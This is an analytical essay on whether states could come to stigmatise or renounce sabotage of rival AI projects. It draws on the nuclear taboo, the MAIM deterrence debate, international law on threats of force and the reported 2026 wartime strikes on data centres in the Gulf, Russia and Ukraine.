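Bundy, who was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson during the Vietnam War, later judged that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He also recalled very little fear that the Soviet Union or China would respond with nuclear weapons on North Vietnam's behalf. American leaders did fear a wider war with China, which would probably have begun with conventional forces, so self-deterrence cannot fully explain their restraint here either. But the Joint Chiefs thought this risk was lower than civilian leaders did, and the disagreement gave moral and political objections more weight.

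Many senior officials now held those objections themselves. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, found nuclear weapons abhorrent. In 1967 a White House official listed seven ways to speed up progress in the war. The last, which he immediately described as "virtually unthinkable", was to create a wasteland in part of North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons. Early the next year, during the siege of American marines at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland convened a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington shut it down for fear of a leak, but rumours still caused a public outcry.

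In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, told State Department planners about hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives. The target would suffer only conventional damage, and in one version the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. The planners opposed every version. Cohen concluded that the taboo covered any nuclear explosion set off in anger, wherever it happened and whatever its effects. If he understood the planners correctly, the stigma no longer depended on how much harm a weapon did.

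President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides prepared Duck Hook, a plan for a massive escalation against North Vietnam that may have included nuclear attacks on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after large protests in the United States. He later claimed that he had considered using nuclear weapons to end the war, while Kissinger denied that the government had considered them in any concrete crisis. Tannenwald thinks Kissinger's denial is overstated. In her view, Nixon probably saw nothing wrong with using nuclear weapons, but other people's opposition constrained him.

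Stigma can therefore restrain a leader who does not share it, as long as he expects others to punish him for the act. But this restraint depends on the act becoming known. Nixon had bombed Cambodia in secret, and Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have refrained from using tactical nuclear weapons if he could have kept that secret too.

### A threat and a private decision in 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, American officials made nuclear threats ranging from vague to fairly plain. American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Iraq had chemical weapons, and experts expected many American casualties if it used them. Yet at Camp David in December 1990, President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq launched a chemical attack.

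The Gulf War was not a hard test of the taboo, because the coalition could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts this but argues that it doesn't fully explain why they weren't used. Small nuclear weapons might have worked well against troops massed in the desert, and the assumption that conventional weapons should come first already implies that nuclear weapons are worse in kind. Schelling was less confident that the restraint would have held. He thought a devastating chemical attack would have created a strong temptation to reply with battlefield nuclear weapons. Bush's decision suggests that he meant to resist that temptation, but he might have changed his mind after such an attack.

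The episode also shows that a threat can remain credible after leaders have privately decided not to carry it out. If the nuclear threats influenced Saddam Hussein at all, they did so after Bush had privately ruled out acting on them, which Saddam had no way of knowing. B likewise cannot know whether A is willing to sabotage its project. If A's leaders secretly resolved never to attack a data centre, their threat would be no weaker, but they could not keep a norm against such attacks secret.

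### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

If the taboo makes the threat of a nuclear attack on non-nuclear states less believable, those states should be bolder towards nuclear powers. Tannenwald notes that China attacked American forces in Korea, Argentina attacked Britain in the Falklands, and Iraq attacked Israel and American forces in 1991. She suggests that widespread disapproval of nuclear weapons may have made these governments more confident that nobody would use them in response.

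Egypt and Syria faced a similar risk in October 1973, when they attacked territory that Israel had occupied since 1967. Israel had nuclear weapons but did not admit it. Schelling (2005) observes that the Egyptian armies across the Suez Canal were perfect nuclear targets, with no civilians nearby. The Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, did not authorise a nuclear attack on them. The stigma against using nuclear weapons may have influenced her, and Egypt and Syria may have counted on that. But they could also reasonably expect Israel to save its nuclear weapons for a threat to its existence, because they were fighting over land it had held for only six years.

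When Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, the islands had fewer than two thousand inhabitants and were thousands of miles from Britain. According to Schelling, Margaret Thatcher did not consider using nuclear weapons even against Argentine ships. Argentina's leaders may have relied on the taboo, as Tannenwald suggests, or they may have thought the islands mattered too little for Britain to fight a nuclear war over them. To choose between these explanations, historians would need to know whether Argentina's leaders thought about British nuclear weapons at all and, if so, why they dismissed them.

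Stigma and low stakes are hard to separate in these cases because both discouraged nuclear use. A nuclear attack over a few islands would have been disgraceful partly because it was so disproportionate. The cases better support a more modest conclusion, that having a terrible weapon does not deter an opponent who doubts that its owner will use it first.

### How strong is the public stigma?

Nixon's caution made sense only if the public would have been outraged. Survey experiments, in which researchers give different groups different versions of a story and compare their answers, cast doubt on this. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that their willingness rose dramatically when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying a critical target. Those who objected seemed to do so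 mainly because they feared a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, a concern that had hardly appeared in Washington's discussions of Korea.

Sagan and Valentino's 2017 experiment used a story about a war with Iran that presented a choice like Truman's in 1945, when the bomb offered a way to end a war quickly and spare American lives. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) count the study among the work that casts doubt on the strength of the taboo, but criticise such experiments for using fictitious stories without real political stakes. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election and used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so that people would judge a challenge to nuclear norms during a polarised campaign.

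Foreign opinion might be a stronger barrier to nuclear use. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC 68, an influential American policy document of 1950, which predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union while proportionately more people abroad would doubt that it was just. Experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, give little support to this prediction. Participants read about scenarios such as a war with Iran or a terrorist group with a deeply buried atomic weapons laboratory, and the researcher varied which country used nuclear weapons. They supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country at least as much as by their own, and between 37 and 54 per cent supported it by foreign countries. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the scenarios resembled the cases in which the taboo is supposed to matter most.

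These results do not settle what a president would do. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, calls the evidence impressive but contested and criticises the theory behind it. Most of Tannenwald's evidence concerns presidents, generals and diplomats, some of whom had thought about nuclear weapons for years, while a survey respondent decides in minutes and bears no responsibility. A leader may also hold back because he expects public outrage, whether or not the public would feel it, but he might change his mind after seeing a favourable poll. The taboo therefore has to rest largely on officials' convictions, with public revulsion as a less dependable support.

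The surveys suggest that ordinary citizens would be a weak obstacle to sabotage. People who would accept a nuclear attack on a critical target would probably accept the shutdown of a data centre if their government told them it would prevent a catastrophe. They might still worry about setting a precedent. A's leaders would have more reason to worry about this than the leaders of a nuclear power attacking a non-nuclear state, because B could quickly use the same methods against A's data centres, while a non-nuclear state could not soon respond in kind.

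### First use and retaliation

Nuclear deterrence survived the taboo because the stigma fell mainly on using nuclear weapons first. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded American forces in Korea, later wrote that using them would be "the ultimate in immorality", except in retaliation or for the survival of the homeland. Because retaliation carried less stigma, each superpower could condemn a first strike and still believe that the other would respond to one with nuclear weapons.

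Threats of first use were weaker. Official American policy relied on such a threat, but McNamara says he privately told Kennedy and Johnson that the United States should never use nuclear weapons first, and that both presidents accepted this. Rusk wrote that he might have made an exception only for a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. Alexander Haig, who helped plan Duck Hook and later became secretary of state, worried that such moral inhibitions would undermine deterrence.

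The Kennedy administration tried to depend less on a nuclear threat it might not carry out. It pressed for stronger conventional forces in Europe, so that a Soviet invasion would not force it to choose between defeat and nuclear war. Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but they too spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing. Schelling calls this arms control, though neither side acknowledged it. A government that doubted its own willingness to sabotage a rival might likewise want another source of security, which is part of the appeal of Mazarr's proposal to invest in resilience.

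### What carries over to sabotage

The nuclear taboo makes an exception for retaliation, so it left intact the central threat of the Cold War, which was to retaliate. MAIM depends on a threat to act first, so a state making that threat could not use the same exception. If governments came to regard attacks on AI facilities as they regard the first use of nuclear weapons, they would stigmatize the act that MAIM threatens.

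A's best defence would be to invoke the exception for survival, arguing that B's bid endangered A's existence. The nuclear record cannot show whether stigma would restrain A in that situation, because Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and the Falklands were all wars that the nuclear power could survive losing. Schelling observes that the superpowers never faced a military emergency that might have tempted them to use nuclear weapons on each other. MAIM is designed for rivals who believe they do face such an emergency, so its supporters can fairly say that decades of restraint in lesser conflicts prove little about how those rivals would act.

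Sabotage should also attract less stigma than a nuclear attack because A could do it secretly, begin with a minor disruption and perhaps kill nobody. Secrecy would matter most to a leader like Nixon, who feared the public reaction more than the act, and less to one like McNamara, who thought the act was wrong. However, MAIM makes secrecy harder to maintain, because if A had publicly threatened to disable any bid by B, it would be the first suspect when B's cooling failed. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that hacking a private company's servers or poisoning its data in peacetime could look like a serious provocation if discovered.

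B could try to make A more reluctant to attack. *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence* argues that a strategist should study everything an opponent fears, including harm the strategist could not inflict, and exploit those fears. B might run hospital systems in the same building as its AI research and make sure foreign journalists knew about it. A's leaders would then have to consider the press coverage of an attack as well as the damage.

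Low casualties might protect A from disgrace less than one would expect. Cohen's audience rejected weapons that would have done only conventional damage. In the 1970s, American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismissed a plan to generate clean electricity by detonating tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. As far as Schelling could tell, they thought that even useful thermonuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way. But all these proposals crossed the same conspicuous line, the use of a nuclear explosion. Sabotage can be a corrupted file, a power cut or a missile, and people are not used to treating these as the same kind of act. If Delaney is right that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, a stigma covering all forms of sabotage would probably be difficult to create.

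A narrower stigma is easier to imagine, and it would form most easily against physical attack. Schelling finds the same all-or-nothing quality in rules about poison gas, the nationality of troops and national borders. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases in China. Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down in North Korea on the way to their targets, to respect the rule that their raids had to start there. Everyone can recognise that a missile hitting a data centre in B has crossed a border, but malware can cross it without anyone noticing.

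A strong stigma against bombing data centres might make cyber sabotage look moderate, and so more acceptable. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo may have shielded other weapons from criticism in this way, by focusing disapproval on one class. A would find it harder to threaten the upper rungs of the escalation ladder but easier to use the lower ones, where Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin anyway. How much this weakened MAIM would depend on whether cyber sabotage could end a bid without the threat of a more severe attack.

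The nuclear taboo also had time to grow. In 1964 Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no country had used nuclear weapons against another, and Schelling thinks this record itself made their use harder to contemplate. There is no comparable record of states refraining from attacks on AI facilities. A government that wanted to keep sabotage acceptable could follow Dulles and Radford's reasoning about Dien Bien Phu and choose an early target that few people would defend.

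Schelling says nobody knows whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if someone had broken it. Another nuclear attack might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima, or it might have convinced governments that the weapons were useful. The effect of the first major act of sabotage against a superintelligence bid could be just as unpredictable. Other governments might copy an attack that stopped a dangerous project and killed nobody, while one that cut off power to a hospital might do more than years of diplomacy to create a norm against strikes.

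## The case for renouncing attacks on AI facilities

Some strategists want governments to promise not to sabotage AI projects, because nobody can predict how governments would react to the first major act of sabotage. In 2026 Mazarr proposed that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, which he describes as a mirror image of MAIM.

These two governments have the most AI facilities to attack and the greatest ability to attack them, so a promise between them would be a natural first step toward a norm.

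Governments have practical reasons to start with a norm against attacking AI facilities and address superintelligence bids later. They already know what an attack on a data centre is, but they would have to negotiate a definition of a bid. A mistaken attack also does immediate harm and may start a war, while a mistaken decision to wait can sometimes be corrected. These reasons are strong only if waiting is fairly safe, and most of the dispute is about whether it is.

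### Resilient Equilibrium

The promise not to attack AI facilities is one of four elements of Mazarr's strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Washington could write the promise into official doctrine and be open about its military posture. Mazarr doubts the two countries trust each other enough for promises to work alone, so he treats promises as a basis for further steps. The governments might cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States might also limit its use of its new AI capabilities so that other countries do not expect it to subjugate them.

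Each government would also gather as much intelligence as it could on the other's AI programme, including which abilities were advancing fastest, and would watch for misuse and loss of control. Each would keep investing in AI and in society's capacity to use it, to avoid falling decisively behind.

The proposal centres on resilience. Governments would hide, disperse, defend and harden their AI facilities and build in redundancy. They would also prepare the rest of society for attacks and accidents involving AI by greatly strengthening cybersecurity, protecting infrastructure, planning for disaster recovery and practising how to work with damaged systems.

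These elements would make A's promise easier to keep. A has less reason to attack B's data centre if it knows what B is doing there, is not far behind and could survive an unpleasant surprise. Because B knows this, it has more reason to believe A. But A's intelligence effort could undermine that belief. A program hidden in B's network to report on a training run might also be able to corrupt the run, and B's engineers could not tell which A intended.

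### The premise of gradual arrival

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to advance unevenly. Some fields, including biology and strategic decision-making, seem to him too complex for progress to keep pace with gains in intelligence. Even where AI helps a lot, people will need years to validate discoveries and manufacture products. He also expects researchers to need approaches beyond today's language models, which would make progress even more uneven. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest.

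Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues supports part of this. A state with a brilliant idea for a weapon still needs time for engineering, production and training. The most important military advantage may go to the country that best reorganises its arms industry, and success at this depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI. If so, A would have several chances to respond to B's lead before that lead became dangerous.

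On this view, sabotage also targets the wrong dangers. Mazarr worries about an accumulation of separate incidents, such as a group trying to make a lethal pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI system that causes harm on its own. He expects rival great powers to be behind few of the deliberate incidents. Destroying B's data centres would do little to stop a terrorist in a third country, and it would end the cooperation that might stop one.

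*AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues for a foreign policy of restraint, under which a rival's lead matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. It also denies that China's pursuit of AI dominance is an existential threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that an intelligence recursion could produce such a lead. They point out that most frontier AI companies are planning for one, and that states cannot base their security on hoping these companies are wrong. The disagreement is more about the speed of the improvements than their size. A thousand small improvements over ten years would give A plenty of time, but if B's AI systems made the same improvements in six months, A might experience them as a single leap.

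Mazarr grants that leaders who expected AI to bring a sudden, decisive advantage might attack, even if they were wrong. He does not think leaders expect this now. American officials assume that they are ahead, and most reports on Chinese thinking describe a long competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared and one side faced possible strategic defeat.

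### What kept the Cold War stable

Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when deterrence relied on nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Both superpowers experimented with weapons and plans for a first strike, but their political leaders recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy. Mazarr instead proposes preserving the ability to retaliate by many different means, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

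This comparison with the Cold War is easy to misapply, because what had to survive then was the means of retaliation, and a data centre is not one. If B obtained superintelligence, A's safety would depend mainly on whether its nuclear forces could still survive an attack. Much of the case for renunciation therefore rests on Fearon's argument that advanced AI would not let an attacker reliably disarm a nuclear power. That argument implies that A could lose the race and still be safe from conquest, but if it is wrong, A may have renounced the only attack that could have stopped B in time.

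Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the same history but put more weight on physical protection. They propose making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the strategy, they compare the race to shooting rapids, where the crew can't control the current or the river's course and its main task is to keep the boat upright.

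The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where it meant being resilient enough to not have to respond to an attack immediately. Frelinger and Mueller want to repeat a transition that took place between the 1950s and the later 1960s. In the 1950s, governments feared a disarming surprise attack. By the later 1960s, both arsenals had become much more survivable, so leaders could take their time in a crisis and a misunderstanding was less likely to be fatal.

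### Protection as a substitute for a norm

Dispersal and hardening protect B's data centre by reducing what an attack would achieve, whereas a norm protects it by making A ashamed to attack. In the opening case, A could stop B's work for months by shutting down one cooling system. If B had copies of the model at several sites and enough spare capacity to resume elsewhere, the same attack might delay the work by a few days, and A would have little reason to risk a crisis.

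In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts protective measures into active defences, concealment and deception, hardening, and resilience through redundancy and the capacity to rebuild. These measures are largely unconditional, since the defender puts them in place before a rival decides whether to attack. They work even against an attacker who feels no shame or expects never to be identified, while a norm would hardly restrain such an attacker.

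But B has to pay for protection in advance, and the protection makes its work less efficient. B also has to protect very different things, because an attacker can choose whatever is left exposed. Concrete may save a building from a missile, but it doesn't protect software or an engineer whom A might bribe or kill. Mueller adds that the American government has limited influence over private companies, which may resist measures that slow them down. A norm would cost much less and could cover people, power lines and suppliers that no government can fully protect.

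Protection would also make a promise easier to give, because A loses little by renouncing an attack that would probably fail. For the same reason, the promise would add little to B's safety. It would matter most in the years before the protection was finished. The Cold War is only modest evidence for the value of such a promise, because the superpowers got through the equivalent period without a mutual promise not to strike first. Submarines and hardened silos probably did more to calm the rivalry than any pledge, which supports Rideout but not making the norm the first priority.

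Hendrycks and Khoja would rather keep AI projects visible and vulnerable. They warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. If B moved its project into hidden and fortified sites, A would lose the ability to monitor or stop it, so A's leaders might attack before the sites were finished. They are particularly concerned about countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, which might prefer outright preventive war if they gave up hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models.

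This objection is more persuasive against concealment than against redundancy. Spare transformers and backup sites hide nothing, and Mueller observes that most protective measures give a state little power to attack others. Concealment is a problem for Mazarr too, because he wants each government to hide parts of its own programme and also to know as much as possible about the other's. Mueller accepts that a state cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that would reassure a rival. He also doubts that such vulnerability would be easy to arrange. The rival would have to believe it could do enough damage, and America's AI industry is large, redundant and mostly privately owned.

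### Does forbidding the attack forbid the threat?

International law makes it hard for a government to condemn attacks on AI facilities while continuing to threaten them. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states both to use force against another state's territory or independence and to threaten to do so. In paragraph 47 of its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that if a use of force would be illegal, for whatever reason, threatening it is illegal too. One of the Court's examples is a threat meant to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". Threatening to bomb a state unless it stops AI research looks very similar.

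Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the Court noted that no government, not even those defending nuclear deterrence, had argued that a state may lawfully threaten an unlawful use of force. The legality of A's threat therefore depends on the legality of the attack. The Charter permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and some lawyers extend this to an imminent attack. In Mueller's summary, pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. A's attack on B would be preventive, so A could lawfully threaten it only if other states accepted a much wider idea of self-defence.

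Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defence because, they argue, the pursuit of total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive. They might find some support in another part of the 1996 opinion, where the Court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote settled the wording. But the Court was still considering self-defence, so A would first have to convince others that B's research amounted to something like an attack.

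The law is less clear about milder sabotage. Lawyers commonly judge a cyber operation by comparing its effects with those of a conventional attack. Overheating B's chips until they fail might count as force, but corrupting a training file probably would not. If it doesn't, paragraph 47 would not apply to a threat to corrupt the file, though the separate rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs might.

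Morality may allow threats that the law forbids. In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the common belief that it is wrong to intend an act one knows to be wrong. He imagined a defender who can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong because the killing would be pointless. Yet forming the intention might be right, because it makes both the attack and the retaliation unlikely.

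Kavka pointed out that a rational and morally good defender could not intend to carry out the threat, because she would know that she would have decisive reasons not to when the time came. She might therefore have a moral reason to corrupt herself, so that she could form the intention that protects everyone.

A government that thought sabotage wrong but useful as a threat would have trouble applying this argument to MAIM. In Kavka's case, retaliation comes too late to prevent the harm, whereas sabotage could still stop B's project after the threat had failed. If A's leaders believe the danger justifies the threat, they may well believe it also justifies the attack, and then they face no paradox. If they believe the attack would be wrong, they can defend the threat only if they expect it to make the attack unnecessary. But under MAIM's escalation ladder, A would carry out mild sabotage to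 show that it is serious, and Kavka's argument does not excuse that sabotage.

A norm against strikes could also condemn threats, as the law does, but A might then stop talking about its red lines while its hackers kept their access to B's cooling system. B would still know that A might attack, but it would know less about what would provoke the attack. The open discussion that Hendrycks and Khoja want would disappear first. To avoid this, a government that renounced attacks would have to give up some of its preparations as well as its public threats.

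### What a renunciation would cost

The main drawback of renouncing attacks is that it would hurt A if superintelligence arrived suddenly. In the model used earlier, with the starting values, if A were certain to keep its promise, a bid would be worth 80 to B and holding back would be worth 30. B would hold back only if the prize were worth less than 50. Mazarr can reasonably expect the prize to be small if progress is gradual and A stays close behind. If he is wrong, the renunciation protects whichever country is racing fastest, most reliably when that country is close to success. B could also spend less on protecting its project and more on finishing it.

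The country that is behind would give up more by making this promise. It would lose one of its few ways to stop the leader, while the leader would give up an attack it has little reason to make and gain some safety for its own data centres. Chinese officials might therefore see an American proposal for mutual renunciation as an attempt to protect an American lead. The offer to hold back in using new capabilities is meant to address this suspicion, but China would most need to trust that offer once the United States had become much stronger.

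An accident would also remain possible if superintelligence arrived gradually. B's project could be slow but careless, and a system far short of superintelligence might do great harm in other countries. Mazarr would rely on resilience to limit the damage. Under a strict renunciation, A could warn B, offer help and prepare its own defences, but it could not shut the project down.

The premise would be weakened if, after AI systems took over a laboratory's research, the time between major improvements fell from months to weeks and the improvements stayed just as large. It would also be weakened if a lead kept growing even though the follower had good chips, skilled researchers and access to published work, if progress in biology and military planning kept up with progress in programming, or if a laboratory could turn new designs into working weapons within weeks. Rapid progress in mathematics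 or programming alone would not refute the premise, which allows some fields to move much faster than others.

A would see some of these signs too late. It might not see a new weapon until B was ready to use it, and B could keep secret that its research had sped up. A's best early evidence might come from its own companies. If their research sped up greatly when they handed it to AI systems, A would have good reason to expect the same in B.

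### Would the promise survive a crisis?

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models a related problem, in which two rivals agree to restrain their AI development. In each period until AGI arrives, a state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As both grow more confident that AGI is near, they expect less time to punish cheating, so verification deters it less. The same reasoning applies to a promise not to attack.

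Suppose, again only for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 1 unit a month to A until superintelligence arrives, and that breaking the promise brings an immediate gain of 12 but ends the restraint. If A sees a 5 per cent chance of arrival each month, it expects restraint to last about 20 months, so it keeps the promise. If the chance rises to 10 per cent, it expects only 10 months, so it attacks, even if its attitude to B has not changed. A's incentive to keep the promise therefore weakens as the danger the promise was meant to manage gets closer.

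The paper that presents the model suggests tying what states receive after AGI to how they behaved before it. For example, B could promise A a share of the benefits as long as A left the project alone. This would give A something to lose even at the last moment, but only if A believed that B would keep its word once B no longer had to.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about the starting point. In his simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other regardless of what the other does, so both sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated interaction and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI. The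 result reflects the payoffs he chose, but it shows that a promise not to sabotage changes the incentive only if a state that breaks it suffers for it.

There are few precedents for a promise not to attack AI facilities. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes one modest foundation, the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because it let leaders keep their own power. A promise not to sabotage a rival is harder to make because it gives up an option that a frightened leader might badly want.

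The Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is a closer comparison. NATO governments put little trust in it. Russia abandoned it in 1993 without being in a crisis, because its conventional forces had become much weaker and it thought it might need to use nuclear weapons first.

A's promise not to attack would be harder to abandon if A also dismantled its means of attacking. If A had no plans to bomb B's data centres and had not trained its forces to do so, a frightened president would have to wait for them to prepare, and A's allies and B would have time to object. The delay would be much shorter for cyber sabotage, because A's intelligence agencies would want to keep their access to B's network for monitoring, and the president could order them to use it for an attack the same night.

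## What attacks on data centres in 2026 show about existing restraint

A government would find it easier to keep a promise not to attack AI facilities if it already thought such attacks disgraceful. The wars of 2026 offer some evidence of whether governments think this, because Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres that year. Their conduct shows what reasons governments thought they had to give for destroying a data centre. It cannot show how A would treat B's data centre in peacetime, because all four were already fighting and none of them said it was trying to stop a superintelligence bid.

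### Iran and the United States

Before dawn on 1 March, just after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. AWS rents out computing power and storage over the internet. A third data centre, in Bahrain, was also damaged, although an article from Georgia Tech says it is less clear that Iran meant to hit it. The article describes the attack as the first in which a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres during a war.

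The drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Millions of people around the Gulf could not pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance, according to a Guardian report cited in *Datacentra poprvé čelí fyzickým útokům*, from Czech television's ČT24. In September AWS said it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had used copies to resume work elsewhere.

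Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centres to expose their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. On 31 March the Guards warned that they would treat 18 American companies in the Gulf as "legitimate targets" for the same reason, according to Simanjuntak's article for the Asia Society. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again on 21 July and said that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) confirms that Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but the contract does not prove that the Bahrain site supported military intelligence.

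The United States attacked data centres too. By early April, a speaker in *Times Radio Tech Report* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, was describing American strikes on Iranian data centres. CNN presents the American attacks as a response to Iran's and counts at least five data centres that the two sides had attacked by August. One belonged to a bank in Tehran, according to 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNN's. Attacking a bank is harder to justify than attacking a Pentagon supplier, unless the armed forces were using the bank's computers.

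In October, after the fighting had stopped, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the war resumed. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* reports that by December Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, was telling CNN that Iran had a list of American economic targets in the region. That category is broader than companies helping American intelligence.

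### Russia and Ukraine

Russia destroyed a backup government data centre in Kyiv with a missile in February 2022, but its attacks became systematic only in September 2026. RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, a Russian-language survey of the campaign, lists about ten commercial sites in Kyiv that Russia hit or claimed to have hit that month. The first strikes caused little trouble because cloud companies switched to backup sites. On 23 September, strikes on the operators New Telco and United DC left about 100,000 households with connection problems. Two days later Russia destroyed Cosmonova's data centre. Several television channels went off the air during the campaign.

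The Russian Defence Ministry gave a military reason each time. It said that New Telco was a key exchange point for the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic, and that United DC carried the international communications of Ukraine's intelligence services. When Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro on 2 December, the ministry said that Ukrainian forces used the site's communications to process intelligence and satellite images, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026).

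Ukraine began to respond in kind on 8 October. Its drones hit a data centre in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, the company that runs Russia's main search engine and much of its cloud computing, ride-hailing and online shopping. They hit a second Yandex site in Kaluga the next day and a third in Vladimir on 11 October. On 14 October they hit a Balakovo site belonging to Sberbank, which is Russia's largest bank and, alongside Yandex, one of its two leading AI developers. On 18 October they hit a St Petersburg data centre serving the social network VKontakte. The Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that payments and taxi bookings failed across Russia and that some courts had to postpone hearings.

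Ukraine's attacks came closer than the others to the kind that MAIM envisages, because they hit computers used to train AI models. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers. Russian state media had reported that the Balakovo site would host the country's biggest supercomputer from 2027. Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on its own data centres. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, says the series appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, but this was the journalists' interpretation.

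Ukraine's explanation is at least as plausible. Martin expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is far from the frontier. Sberbank puts the gap at up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university puts it at three to five years. Yandex was also an attractive target for a country that wanted Russians to notice the war. A senior official who knew about the operation said Ukraine wanted to show Russia that two could play this game, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026). The article, from an Armenian news site, also says the strikes were meant to disrupt services for military planning and communications.

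The damage is evidence about whether sabotage can stop an AI project. Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other sites, and it later recovered all but 2.84 per cent of the affected customer data, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. The supercomputers would be much harder to replace because they ran on American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make difficult to buy. Yandex has not said how badly the supercomputers were damaged, but soot can ruin electronics that a fire does not reach. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, doubted that Yandex could repair the machines within a year, if at all.

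Copies protect a service better than a training run, because a service needs only modest spare capacity elsewhere, while a large training run needs thousands of scarce chips in one place. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that frontier projects are exposed. However, the United States could replace lost chips far more easily than Russia can. Yandex had also rehearsed for losing one data centre, not three in four days, so a better prepared developer might lose less.

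Storing copies abroad helped Ukraine in particular. Oleksandr Olshansky, president of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost, told Stokel-Walker, in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, that a Russian attack had destroyed his data centre in Kyiv. He had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, so only about one customer in 20 suffered. Russia would have had to attack a NATO member to reach that capacity. Russian law, by contrast, requires companies to keep data in Russia. By November, some Russian companies were looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*.

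### When the law of war permits an attack

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight. A separate body of law governs when a state may use or threaten force at all. Whether a target is lawful therefore doesn't depend on which side started the war.

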